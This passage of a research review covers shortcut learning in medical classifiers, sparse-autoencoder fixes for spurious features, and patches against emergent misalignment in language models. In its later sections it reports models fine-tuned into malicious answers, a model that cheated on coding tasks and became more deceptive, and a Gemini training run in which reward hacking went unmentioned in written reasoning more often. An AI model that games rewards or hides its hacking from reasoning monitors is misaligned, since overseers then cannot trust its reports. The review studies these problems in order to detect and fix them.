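Probes examine a model's internal features, so they might reveal a shortcut that a map misses. Using planted cues, Boland and colleagues found that noise affected early layers and a small square affected later ones. Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MedCLIP, using the Spanish PadChest collection. They compared images with and without drains, and images from two manufacturers' X-ray machines.

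When the probes predicted an enlarged heart, their confidence followed a similar course for both manufacturers and showed no sign of a shortcut. For pneumothorax, it rose sharply in the early layers, as it had with planted noise, so the model could have been using noise from the machines. But images from one manufacturer also carried a letter "R", a local cue, and that manufacturer's test images included only four cases of pneumothorax. The researchers could not tell which kind of cue, if either, was responsible.

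Nearly all the probes' results were overconfident to some degree, and the PadChest data included a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases. Training such probes requires diagnoses, and interpreting them requires knowing which images contain the suspected cue. At a new hospital, they could help identify where to investigate, but they would not give an early warning without those labels. Pedersen and colleagues did not test whether the patterns predict failure at an outside hospital.

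### Estimating the loss in advance

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, try to predict a model's external performance before anyone has outside data. They train a second model on scrambled versions of the original data. For radiographs, they shuffle the pixels within each image, which destroys the anatomy but preserves the overall mix of light and dark. If the second model can still predict the diagnosis, it must be using something other than visible anatomy, and the researchers treat this as evidence of a shortcut. Their estimate is

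estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − AUROC on shuffled data + 0.5.

Adding back 0.5 means that the formula subtracts only what the second model achieves beyond guessing.

| Training data → outside data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated external | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC → CheXpert (X-ray) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert → MIMIC (X-ray) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
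| Public → Toronto (COVID-19 X-ray) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic → radiotherapy scans (lung CT) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| German → Russian (heart recordings) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Boston → Toronto (discharge notes) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Across all the datasets, internal tests overestimated external AUROC by 0.20 on average, while the formula underestimated it by 0.04. The models trained on shuffled data had an average AUROC of only 0.52 on shuffled outside data, so most of what they had learned was specific to the original source, as the method assumes.

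Some of the errors were much larger than the average. The estimate for heart recordings was too low by 0.18, and for models trained on CheXpert, the ordinary internal score was closer to the true external score than the estimate was. The formula also gives a model the same estimate for every outside hospital, because it uses only the original data. For example, it predicted 0.73 for the MIMIC model, which scored 0.73 on CheXpert and 0.76 at the NIH.

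Ong Ly and colleagues note that shuffling can't detect a shortcut that leaves the mix of pixel values unchanged. Shuffling can also make real evidence of disease look like a shortcut if the disease changes that mix. The second model shows what a network could learn from shuffled images, but a repaired model may no longer use that information. To evaluate a fix made during training, developers would have to apply the same fix when training on the shuffled data.

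### From explanations to local checks

Explanations are more useful for forming and testing hypotheses than for certifying a model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues such as a hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background in training images. When the researchers knew what to look for, attribution maps and a method based on concept directions could confirm that a model used the tag or stripes. The methods were less effective for the blur, and none reliably revealed a cue that the user didn't already suspect. Maps could also suggest that a model relied on a cue it didn't use.

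In a study with 200 participants, no explanation method helped people who had not been told about possible cues. Among people who had been told, only the concept method helped, and only when the cues were visible. The question isn't settled, because *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

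An explanation can still suggest what to test next. When Zhang, Lam and colleagues examined one network's confident pneumothorax predictions on MIMIC, 15 of the 18 correct ones relied mainly on the upper right lung. All eight false alarms did too. The network may have learned where pneumothorax usually appeared at the first hospital instead of what it looks like, but 26 images are too few to establish this.

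*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that makes such comparisons more systematic. It divides images into regions and ranks the regions by their importance to three models: the one under examination, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a suspected attribute such as sex. The examined model may be using sex as a shortcut if its ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced model's ranking does. OSCAR can work even when people can't see the cue, but someone has to name the attribute and supply labels for it.

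Once staff suspect a visible cue, they can edit it as DeGrave and colleagues edited the markers. For example, they could add the local marker to some images, replace random patches of the same size in others, and compare how much the scores change. This test requires no diagnoses, so staff could run it on the repaired and unrepaired models before doctors confirm the first diagnosis. It would show whether the fix still works for that marker at the new hospital, but not whether the model now relies on another cue.

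Staff need some confirmed diagnoses to find out whether the model detects disease, though a few may be enough to reveal a severe failure. If sensitivity for edema were still 42%, the model would have about a 0.4% chance of missing ten cases in a row, so ten straight misses would be strong evidence that sensitivity had fallen. Staff would need more cases to adjust the threshold accurately or detect a smaller loss.

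Staff also need to choose these cases carefully. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that each hospital contributing to a dataset should supply both positive and negative images, and that clinicians should help identify possible shortcuts. For a pneumothorax detector, that means looking for pneumothorax patients without drains. A random sample would contain few of them, since only 18 of the 3,000 Hanoi radiographs showed any pneumothorax. At that rate, a hospital would need about 5,000 radiographs to find 30 cases, and some of those patients would already have drains. Searching patient records for images taken before treatment would be quicker.

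## Removing spurious features from language-model classifiers

Text also contains shortcuts that classifiers can use. The layout of a hospital note may show which department wrote it, and a pronoun in a biography can help a classifier guess the person's job. Ahsan and colleagues made a skin-image network rely less on bandages by switching off latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and other researchers use the same method in language models.

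### Subtracting latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of activations **x** for each token at each layer. An SAE splits this vector into

**x** = Σ fᵢ**v**ᵢ + **b** + **e**,

where fᵢ is the activation of latent i, **v**ᵢ is the direction that the latent adds (its decoder direction), **b** is a constant and **e** is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. To ablate a chosen set S of latents, developers subtract only what those latents contribute:

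**x**′ = **x** − Σ fᵢ**v**ᵢ, summed over the latents in S.

Ablating a latent removes only that latent's contribution to a token's vector. If a latent for line breaks has an activation of 3 on one token and 0 on the next, the ablation subtracts 3**v** from the first token's vector, where **v** is the latent's decoder vector, and doesn't change the second. Linear erasure, by contrast, removes its target direction from every vector.

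*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to repair classifiers with such ablations. In the paper's SAEs, the error **e** accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. A method that passed on only the SAE's reconstruction would lose this error and any useful evidence in it.

### Gender in professional biographies

Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for training data in which the shortcut predicts every label. For training, they kept only the male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, so there were no female professors or male nurses with which to rebalance the data. They note that the same problem can arise when each class comes from a different source, and cite Zech's hospital study.

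SHIFT has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of a language model, here the small Pythia-70M.
2. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's predictions, and keep the most influential ones.
3. Have a person look at the texts that activate each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Ablate the irrelevant latents.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with the ablation in place.

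Switching off thousands of latents one by one would be slow, so the second step estimates each latent's effect from a gradient. If a latent has activation f and the classifier's loss is m, setting the latent to zero changes the loss by roughly −f × ∂m/∂f. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten points between zero and f.

This step selected 67 latents. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, where 50% means no link between the two.

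| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The classifier did not relearn the gender shortcut during retraining, even though gender still predicted every training label. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was higher when people chose which latents to remove than when an automatic method chose them using balanced labels.

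### Was the sparse autoencoder necessary?

Gender may be an unusually easy cue to remove from biographies, because pronouns and titles reveal it directly. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests this by ablating only the ten chosen latents that act on individual tokens, before the model has processed any context. Accuracy was 85.6% overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Ablating only the other 45 latents gave 84% and 58.5%.

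A simpler fix did even better. A classifier trained on the model's first layer, after pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies, scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% in the worst group. The advantage depended on the layer, since accuracy was only 86.5% at the fourth layer, which SHIFT had used. The post concludes that the biographies are a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A better test would use a shortcut that developers can't remove by deleting words.

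A later paper, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), selects latents by training a sparse linear classifier on them. In three language models, this method matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy with fewer latents and less computing time. But the paper used the same biographies, so the same objection applies.

### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated SHIFT by replacing the human judge with a language model. The judge made little difference to which SAEs did well: scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes an automated version called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). It ablates the latents that most affect a classifier trained to predict the shortcut, then calculates

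SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased).

A_biased and A_ablated are the classifier's accuracies before and after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended task, all measured on balanced data. Suppose the biased classifier scores 60% and the oracle 90%. If ablation raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 72%, it recovers 12 of a possible 30 points, so the SCR score is 0.4. If ablation lowers the accuracy to 57%, the score is −0.1.

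*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (November 2026) uses the score with 2 to 100 latents ablated. Its tasks are identifying professions in biographies, where gender is the shortcut, and separating product category from sentiment in Amazon reviews.

Typical scores are modest. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested a widely used SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Ablating 10 latents gave a score of 0.17 and ablating 500 gave 0.35, so most of the lost accuracy was not recovered in either case. On the same scale, SHIFT's original result works out to 0.86 before retraining, but SHIFT used human judgement and SAEs at many points in the model, so the figures are not directly comparable.

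The SCR score is also unreliable for choosing between SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and added a perfect one for comparison. With 10 latents ablated, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 ablated, better SAEs tended to score worse (correlation −0.64). Chanin advises researchers not to use SCR. These faults affect how SAEs are ranked, but the accuracy after ablation still measures how well a particular classifier did on a particular test.

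The test biographies come from the same collection as the training biographies, and only the link between gender and profession changes, so this is not an external test. The same is true of the balanced tests of medical images. If professors also tended to have longer biographies than nurses, a classifier could rely on length and still get a perfect SCR score.

### Formatting in hospital notes

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) applied SAE ablation to models that predict from an intensive care patient's discharge note whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their method, CAST, is meant to stop models from relying on templates, separators and other features of a note that do not describe the patient. They used 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV, a collection of patient records. About 3.7% of the notes were followed by a death within the 30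 days.

The researchers used two language models pretrained on clinical text: ClinicalBERT, and Clinical-Longformer, which can read longer passages. For each model, they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 8,192 latents on 200,000 notes. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then labelled each active latent using the ten passages that activated it most. It described what the passages had in common, assigned a category and judged whether the latent was related to mortality.

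Mu and Chen ran this labelling three times and suppressed a latent only if all three runs classed it as a formatting or de-identification artefact and as unrelated to mortality. About half of the latents flagged in at least one run met this standard. The suppressed latents responded to line breaks, list markers, section headings and the placeholders that replace personal details in MIMIC notes.

CAST uses the formula above to subtract these latents' contributions at one layer. It freezes the model up to that layer and trains the later layers on the edited activations, so those later layers learn the task without the suppressed cues. Concept ablation fine-tuning had already combined ablation with training in general-purpose language models.

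For comparison, Mu and Chen also deleted the identified artefacts from the text before ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows AUROC on held-out MIMIC-IV patients. TopK and Matryoshka are two types of SAE. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token, and Matryoshka arranges latents in nested groups, from broad to specific.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
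|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, CAST with a TopK SAE raised AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858, while deleting the artefacts from the text raised it to 0.855. The SAE was useful here for finding the artefacts, but removing them with it worked only slightly better than deleting them from the text. In the other three settings, deletion slightly lowered AUROC, and CAST did better.

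CAST's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was statistically significant in four of the eight comparisons, and AUROC fell slightly in three others. The significance test resampled the test notes but used only one training run per model, so it did not account for chance differences between runs.

Some of the other gains may come from a shift in the model's output scores. At the default threshold of 0.5, CAST applied at layer 11 raised ClinicalBERT's F1, which balances missed deaths against false alarms, from 0.260 to 0.296. When Mu and Chen chose the best threshold on validation data, F1 was 0.294 without CAST and 0.300 with it. A hospital could have obtained most of that improvement by adjusting the threshold.

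In a control experiment on ClinicalBERT, suppressing latents labelled as artefacts improved performance, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related latents reduced it. This supports the choice of latents, because it shows that the labels carry information about which latents help performance. The experiment did not suppress a random set of latents for comparison, so it does not show how much of the improvement depended on removing artefacts specifically.

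### What the repaired model still used

Mu and Chen also estimated how much each remaining latent contributed to predictions. Many of the strongest contributions made medical sense. For example, mentions of palliative care raised the predicted risk, and mentions of walking independently lowered it.

Others are harder to explain. The largest upward contribution Mu and Chen list came from a latent for a "soft" abdomen, which is usually a normal finding. Another strong latent was labeled "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but its example passage mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage. That reads more like standard advice on when a patient should call the hospital. If so, the model still relied on template text after CAST had removed the line breaks and headings. Mu and Chen did not test whether the model's dependence on such text had grown, so these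 examples can't establish relocation, but they do show that a medical label is weak evidence that a latent represents disease.

### Two databases, one hospital

Mu and Chen also tested the models, without further training, on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, an older collection covering 2001 to 2012. With CAST, ClinicalBERT's AUROC was higher in all six comparisons, rising from 0.826 to 0.842 at layer 11 with a TopK SAE, but Clinical-Longformer's was lower in four of six.

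The templates, doctors and record system had changed between the two collections, so the test provides some evidence that the ClinicalBERT result holds over time. But both collections come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and MIMIC-III also supplied 120,000 of the notes used to train the SAEs. Mu and Chen do not present this as a test of distribution shift, and they list the single institution as a limitation.

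The case for using CAST in deployment is therefore untested. An external test could give a very different result. The discharge-note model that Ong Ly and colleagues examined, for example, did much worse in Toronto than in Boston. One group of suppressed cues may not exist in a hospital's own records, which contain real names and dates instead of MIMIC's placeholders. Other hospitals will also have headings and templates that the labelling did not cover.

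### Would another training run find the same latents?

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different latents. If a fix depends on latents that only one SAE finds, its result may reflect that SAE more than the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

Li trained five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in each of three settings and matched their latents by direction. For each matched pair, Li ablated one latent, then separately its counterpart in the other SAE, and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the distance between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

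| Setting | Matched pairs that passed | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions, so many of the successes reflect something real in the image models. But even in the best setting, three in ten pairs failed, and building a replacement from several latents raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560.

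Matching directions are not enough, because two latents can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image. Li therefore compared what they add at the edited layer. The relative error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Two latents with identical directions and equal strength have an error of 0.4 if ρ is 0.8, which is above the limit of 0.25. This check made only 23 to 34 wrong predictions among the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Li devised it after seeing the main results, but it also worked well on new images.

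A developer who retrains an SAE should therefore recheck a fix, even if the new latents look like the old ones. Li ablated single latents in image models, whereas CAST suppresses many at once in text models. Large sets might be more stable, since earlier work cited by Li found that groups of directions can recur across training runs when individual latents do not. All of Li's images came from one collection, so the study does not show whether ablations also carry over to new data.

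Training methods can improve the stability of SAEs. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) aligns the direction that activates each latent with the direction the latent adds by setting the dot product of the two vectors to 1. SAEs trained this way from different starting points had more similar directions. Their SCR scores were higher for Pythia-160M at every sparsity level tested, but slightly lower for Gemma-2-2B when few latents were active. The study measured stability only by comparing directions, so it doesn't show whether ablations would have the same effects across these SAEs.

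### Active latents and influential latents

A latent can be strongly associated with a behaviour but have little effect on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the latent that a standard statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", whereas ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

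A score based only on activations and outputs provably can't, in general, determine the effect of an ablation. Ordinary text shows how the output varies with the activations it produces, but an ablation can move the activations in a direction that ordinary text never does. The gradient supplies the missing information about how the output changes in that direction.

Across four language models, gradient estimates correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes. The probes did worse than chance partly because they read only the last token, while many influential latents were active only on earlier ones. In those cases a probe predicted no change, which counted as an error. Gradient estimates became inaccurate when the changes to the activations were very large.

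These findings support choosing latents by a gradient-based estimate, as SHIFT does, rather than by correlation, as Ahsan and colleagues did. CAST chooses latents from the text that activates them, so some of the latents it suppresses may not have influenced the predictions. Mu and Chen later made gradient estimates that closely matched the true effects in 30 test notes (average rank correlation 0.976), but they used the estimates only to audit the model.

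The most influential latents are not always the best to remove. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tried to reduce demographic bias in Gemma-2-9B without impairing its ability to recognise demographic groups. Choosing latents by influence worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, but choosing them by correlation worked better for bias about education.

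### Latents on unfamiliar text

SAEs can learn shortcuts too. If two features usually occur together in training text, an SAE can use fewer latents by merging them, so a latent for words starting with S may come to respond only to short words. Similarly, ablating a latent for section headings could miss headings in an unfamiliar style. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* by replacing 30% of the tokens with "..." while training the SAE, which breaks up common combinations.

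Probes trained on SAE latents did worse than probes trained on the original activations when tested on eight datasets that differed from their training data. Masking improved the average AUROC of the latent-based probes by about 1.5 points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 for Gemma-2-2B, but they still did worse than the activation-based probes.

Masking had mixed effects on SCR. For Pythia, with 160 latents active at a time, the score rose from 0.08 to 0.20. For Gemma, it rose from 0.23 to 0.30 with 40 active latents but fell from 0.23 to 0.21 with 20. The fall may be noise, since Chanin found that differences of up to 0.03 could arise by chance when ablating 10 latents, and up to 0.09 when ablating 500.

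None of these experiments ablated a shortcut in one hospital's notes and then tested the classifier on another's. Developers could start by running the SAE on the new hospital's notes and checking whether the suppressed latents still respond to headings and separators, which requires no patient outcomes. If the latents stay inactive, subtracting them removes nothing, and the classifier still receives any formatting cues in those notes.

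## Safety patches in language models outside the conditions they were built for

SHIFT and CAST repair classifiers, which choose among fixed answers that researchers can mark right or wrong. Developers also apply feature interventions to chatbots, for example to stop a model from recommending crimes. Such a safety patch, like a repair to a pneumothorax detector, can fail when people use the model in conditions that its developers never tested.

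### How far the hospital comparison goes

The prompts that developers use to find and test a patch correspond to the training hospital, and later users, with their own tasks, languages and phrasing, correspond to the new hospital. An external test of a patch therefore needs prompts that developers did not use to choose which latents to change, how strongly to change them or which version of the model to keep.

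Nobody can list every use of a chatbot, whereas researchers can list the hospitals that might use a detector and test it at some of them. A patch that works for financial questions and coding tasks may therefore still fail in an unfamiliar language or a very long conversation. Attackers also search for inputs that defeat a patch.

Misbehaviour is harder to label than disease. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expresses a wish for more power. Other researchers use different definitions, and most have another language model grade the answers. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that one such grader used only about ten different scores on a 100-point scale, so counting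 the answers that scored below 30 mostly meant counting how often the grader gave one particular score.

Developers and their customers often keep fine-tuning a language model, whereas a hospital can run the same detector for years. Further training can weaken a patch even if users' requests stay the same.

### Latents that control misalignment

Much of the research on these patches concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented similar code as material for a security course. The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions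 and 6% of the time on a set of 48.

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o:

1. They trained an SAE on activations from the model's middle layer, which gave 2.1 million latents.
2. They put 44 questions to the model before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept about 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these latents, adding a multiple of the latent's direction **v** to the activations **h** at every token: **h**′ = **h** + α**v**.
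4. They kept the ten latents that caused the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The patch applies the same operation, with a negative α, to a misaligned model. Unlike the ablations in SHIFT and CAST, it subtracts the same vector everywhere, even where the latent is inactive.

The strongest latent, which the team named the "toxic persona", activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm. Turning the toxic persona down suppressed misalignment both in models trained on insecure code and in models trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and cars, so the patch worked across fine-tuning tasks. The evidence that it works on new questions is weaker, because the team used the same 44 questions to choose the latents and to measure most of the results.

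On a wider set of prompts, different latents controlled different kinds of misbehaviour. Turning up the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its accuracy, while turning up a sarcasm latent did reduce it. No misaligned model behaved quite like the original model steered with any single latent. A patch that acts on one latent could therefore stop the most shocking answers but still let through inaccurate ones.

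The toxic persona latent also worked well as a warning of misalignment. The increase in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the 44 questions but was more deceptive in other tests, so a latent found through one kind of misbehaviour also indicated another.

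*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar features in other open models, which it compares before and after harmful fine-tuning. In all of them, features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became more active, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious link to alignment and tracked, for example, particular tokens or the structure of the prompt. Developers who suppressed the features that changed most would mostly be suppressing formatting, so they need to test each feature's effect, as Wang and colleagues did.

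### Intervening during training

Developers can also intervene during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes chosen directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model must learn its task without them. CAST applies the same idea to hospital notes.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025 with Anthropic, provide a direction without an SAE. Developers take the mean difference in activations between answers that show a trait, such as malice, and answers that do not. They can subtract this vector while people use the model, or add it during fine-tuning, which is called preventative steering. The added vector already supplies the trait during training, so the weights change less to produce it. Developers stop adding the vector when training ends.

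Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise latents instead of deleting them. They chose 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, by a procedure much like Wang's. During fine-tuning, they compared each latent's activation z with its activation z₀ in a frozen copy of the original model. For a latent that promotes misalignment, the training loss becomes

L = L(task) + λ max(0, z − z₀)²,

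where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original activation is 2, an activation of 3 adds λ to the loss, and one of 1.5 adds nothing. For latents that oppose misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

They tested the method in several settings that differed from the one used to choose the latents:

| What was new | Effect on misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Test questions | Fell from 40% to 21% with a moderate penalty and to 2.8% with a very strong one |
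| Test questions, with later layers frozen | Fell from 38% to 3% |
| Fine-tuning task | Fell by 93% on average across six tasks |
| Model | Fell substantially in two smaller models |
| Length of training | Gradually returned |

The penalty worked well on questions that had played no part in choosing the latents, and latents found with bad financial advice also worked for insecure code and bad legal advice. As with hospital models, results were better in the internal test, which used the same questions as the search for latents. The test on other models shows only that the procedure carries over, because each model needed its own SAE and a new search.

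The side effects depended on the strength of the penalty. At the strongest setting in the first row, 12% of answers were incoherent. In the six-task test, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. The trained task was to give bad advice in one subject, so the model had to keep this narrow misbehaviour while losing the broad misbehaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their method with preventative steering, with steering the finished model and with two methods that don't target internal features. Their method reduced misalignment more for the same task performance, although they ran the comparison themselves.

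### Deleting a persona

Nadaf tested an operation close to CAFT on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. To find the directions in the model's activations, Nadaf had it read the same answer twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. Since only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected the supposed speaker. Directions found this way in four unrelated subject areas overlapped strongly.

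Deleting these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across 83 groups of questions, while deleting the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf chose the directions before any harmful training, so the result does not depend on seeing the misaligned model first.

The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach, cutting the share of answers that followed the training task from 90% to zero. Part of this drop follows from how it was measured, because the task was to give reckless advice and the same alignment scores determined both results. But the deletion may also have removed the model's ability to portray a bad character at all, much as LEACE removed evidence of disease from the pneumothorax detector along with evidence of the drain. A customer with a harmless task might lose little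 performance, since a model trained on harmless data kept its task performance under the same deletion, though Nadaf does not treat this as independent evidence.

The timing of the deletion made a large difference. When Nadaf deleted the directions only while an already misaligned model was answering, misalignment fell by 36%, with an uncertainty range of 17% to 52%. Either the trained model had other ways of producing the behaviour, or deletion at that stage is a weaker intervention.

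The form of the intervention also matters. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) deleted a persona direction during the training of two other models, and misalignment fell in both. But when they subtracted a fixed amount of it during training, misalignment in a smaller model rose from 24% to 51%. Deletion sets the activation along the direction to zero, whereas subtraction can make it negative, and training may then push it back up. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that the two operations are not interchangeable.

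### Misbehaviour that returns by another route

The last row of the BLOCK-EM table is the closest case of relocation among these patches. Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the harmful fine-tuning beyond one pass through the data, and misalignment came back even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations:

- The 20 latents might have changed their meaning during training. This seems less likely, because the SAE still reconstructed the model's activations well.
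- The layers after the penalty might have learned to work around it. But misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen.
- The model might have begun to use other features at or before the penalised layer.

The evidence favours the last explanation. When the researchers replaced the activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model, the misalignment disappeared. They then searched again and found other latents in the same layer that could control the behaviour. When they repeated the training and penalised both sets, misalignment stayed lower but was not eliminated.

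The model seems to have come to depend more on the other latents, whereas Alavi's logistic model only lost accidental support. The training data rewarded bad advice throughout, which kept pushing the model towards another way of producing it. Later training on harmless data would not create the same pressure.

A second case comes from Google, although it involved a penalty on what a model wrote rather than a feature intervention. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini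 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in step with those signs, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

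This small run contributed to no production model, and it doesn't show what a penalty on internal features would do. It does show that a developer could be misled by judging the training on the model's written reasoning, which seemed much improved even though the solutions contained more hacking.

### Removal or suppression?

Nadaf proposes a test of whether a patch has removed a behaviour or only suppressed it. The test adds the persona directions back to the patched model in increasing amounts and records the amount at which misbehaviour reappears. If the patch removed the underlying mechanism, the patched model should need a larger amount than the original model to misbehave.

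Nadaf applied this test to a model whose weights had been edited after training to remove the persona directions. Misbehaviour returned to the same level as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97% of them lay in the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. Two other edits also failed. All three changed essentially the same part of the weights, so an edit elsewhere might do better.

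The test is practical before release because it needs no new users and no knowledge of their requests. But it covers only one known route to misbehaviour. When misalignment returned in the penalised Llama model, the model used other latents, which a test that added back only the original 20 could miss.

### Patches and later training

A patch may have to work on a model that someone else has trained further. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports encouraging results from a test of this. The researchers extracted an honesty vector from Llama-3.3-70B, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Adding the original vector reduced it to 24.2% with one steering method and 20.8% with another.

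The vector worked even better on honesty, the behaviour it was meant for. Training had lowered the model's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%. The paper concludes that harmful training had not changed the honesty direction. The results show at least that the old direction was still useful, though about half the misaligned answers remained.

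Further training can also correct misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that training on insecure code had misaligned and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps, or little more than a hundred examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a broader set of tests, all the misbehaviours decreased, but some stayed above their original levels.

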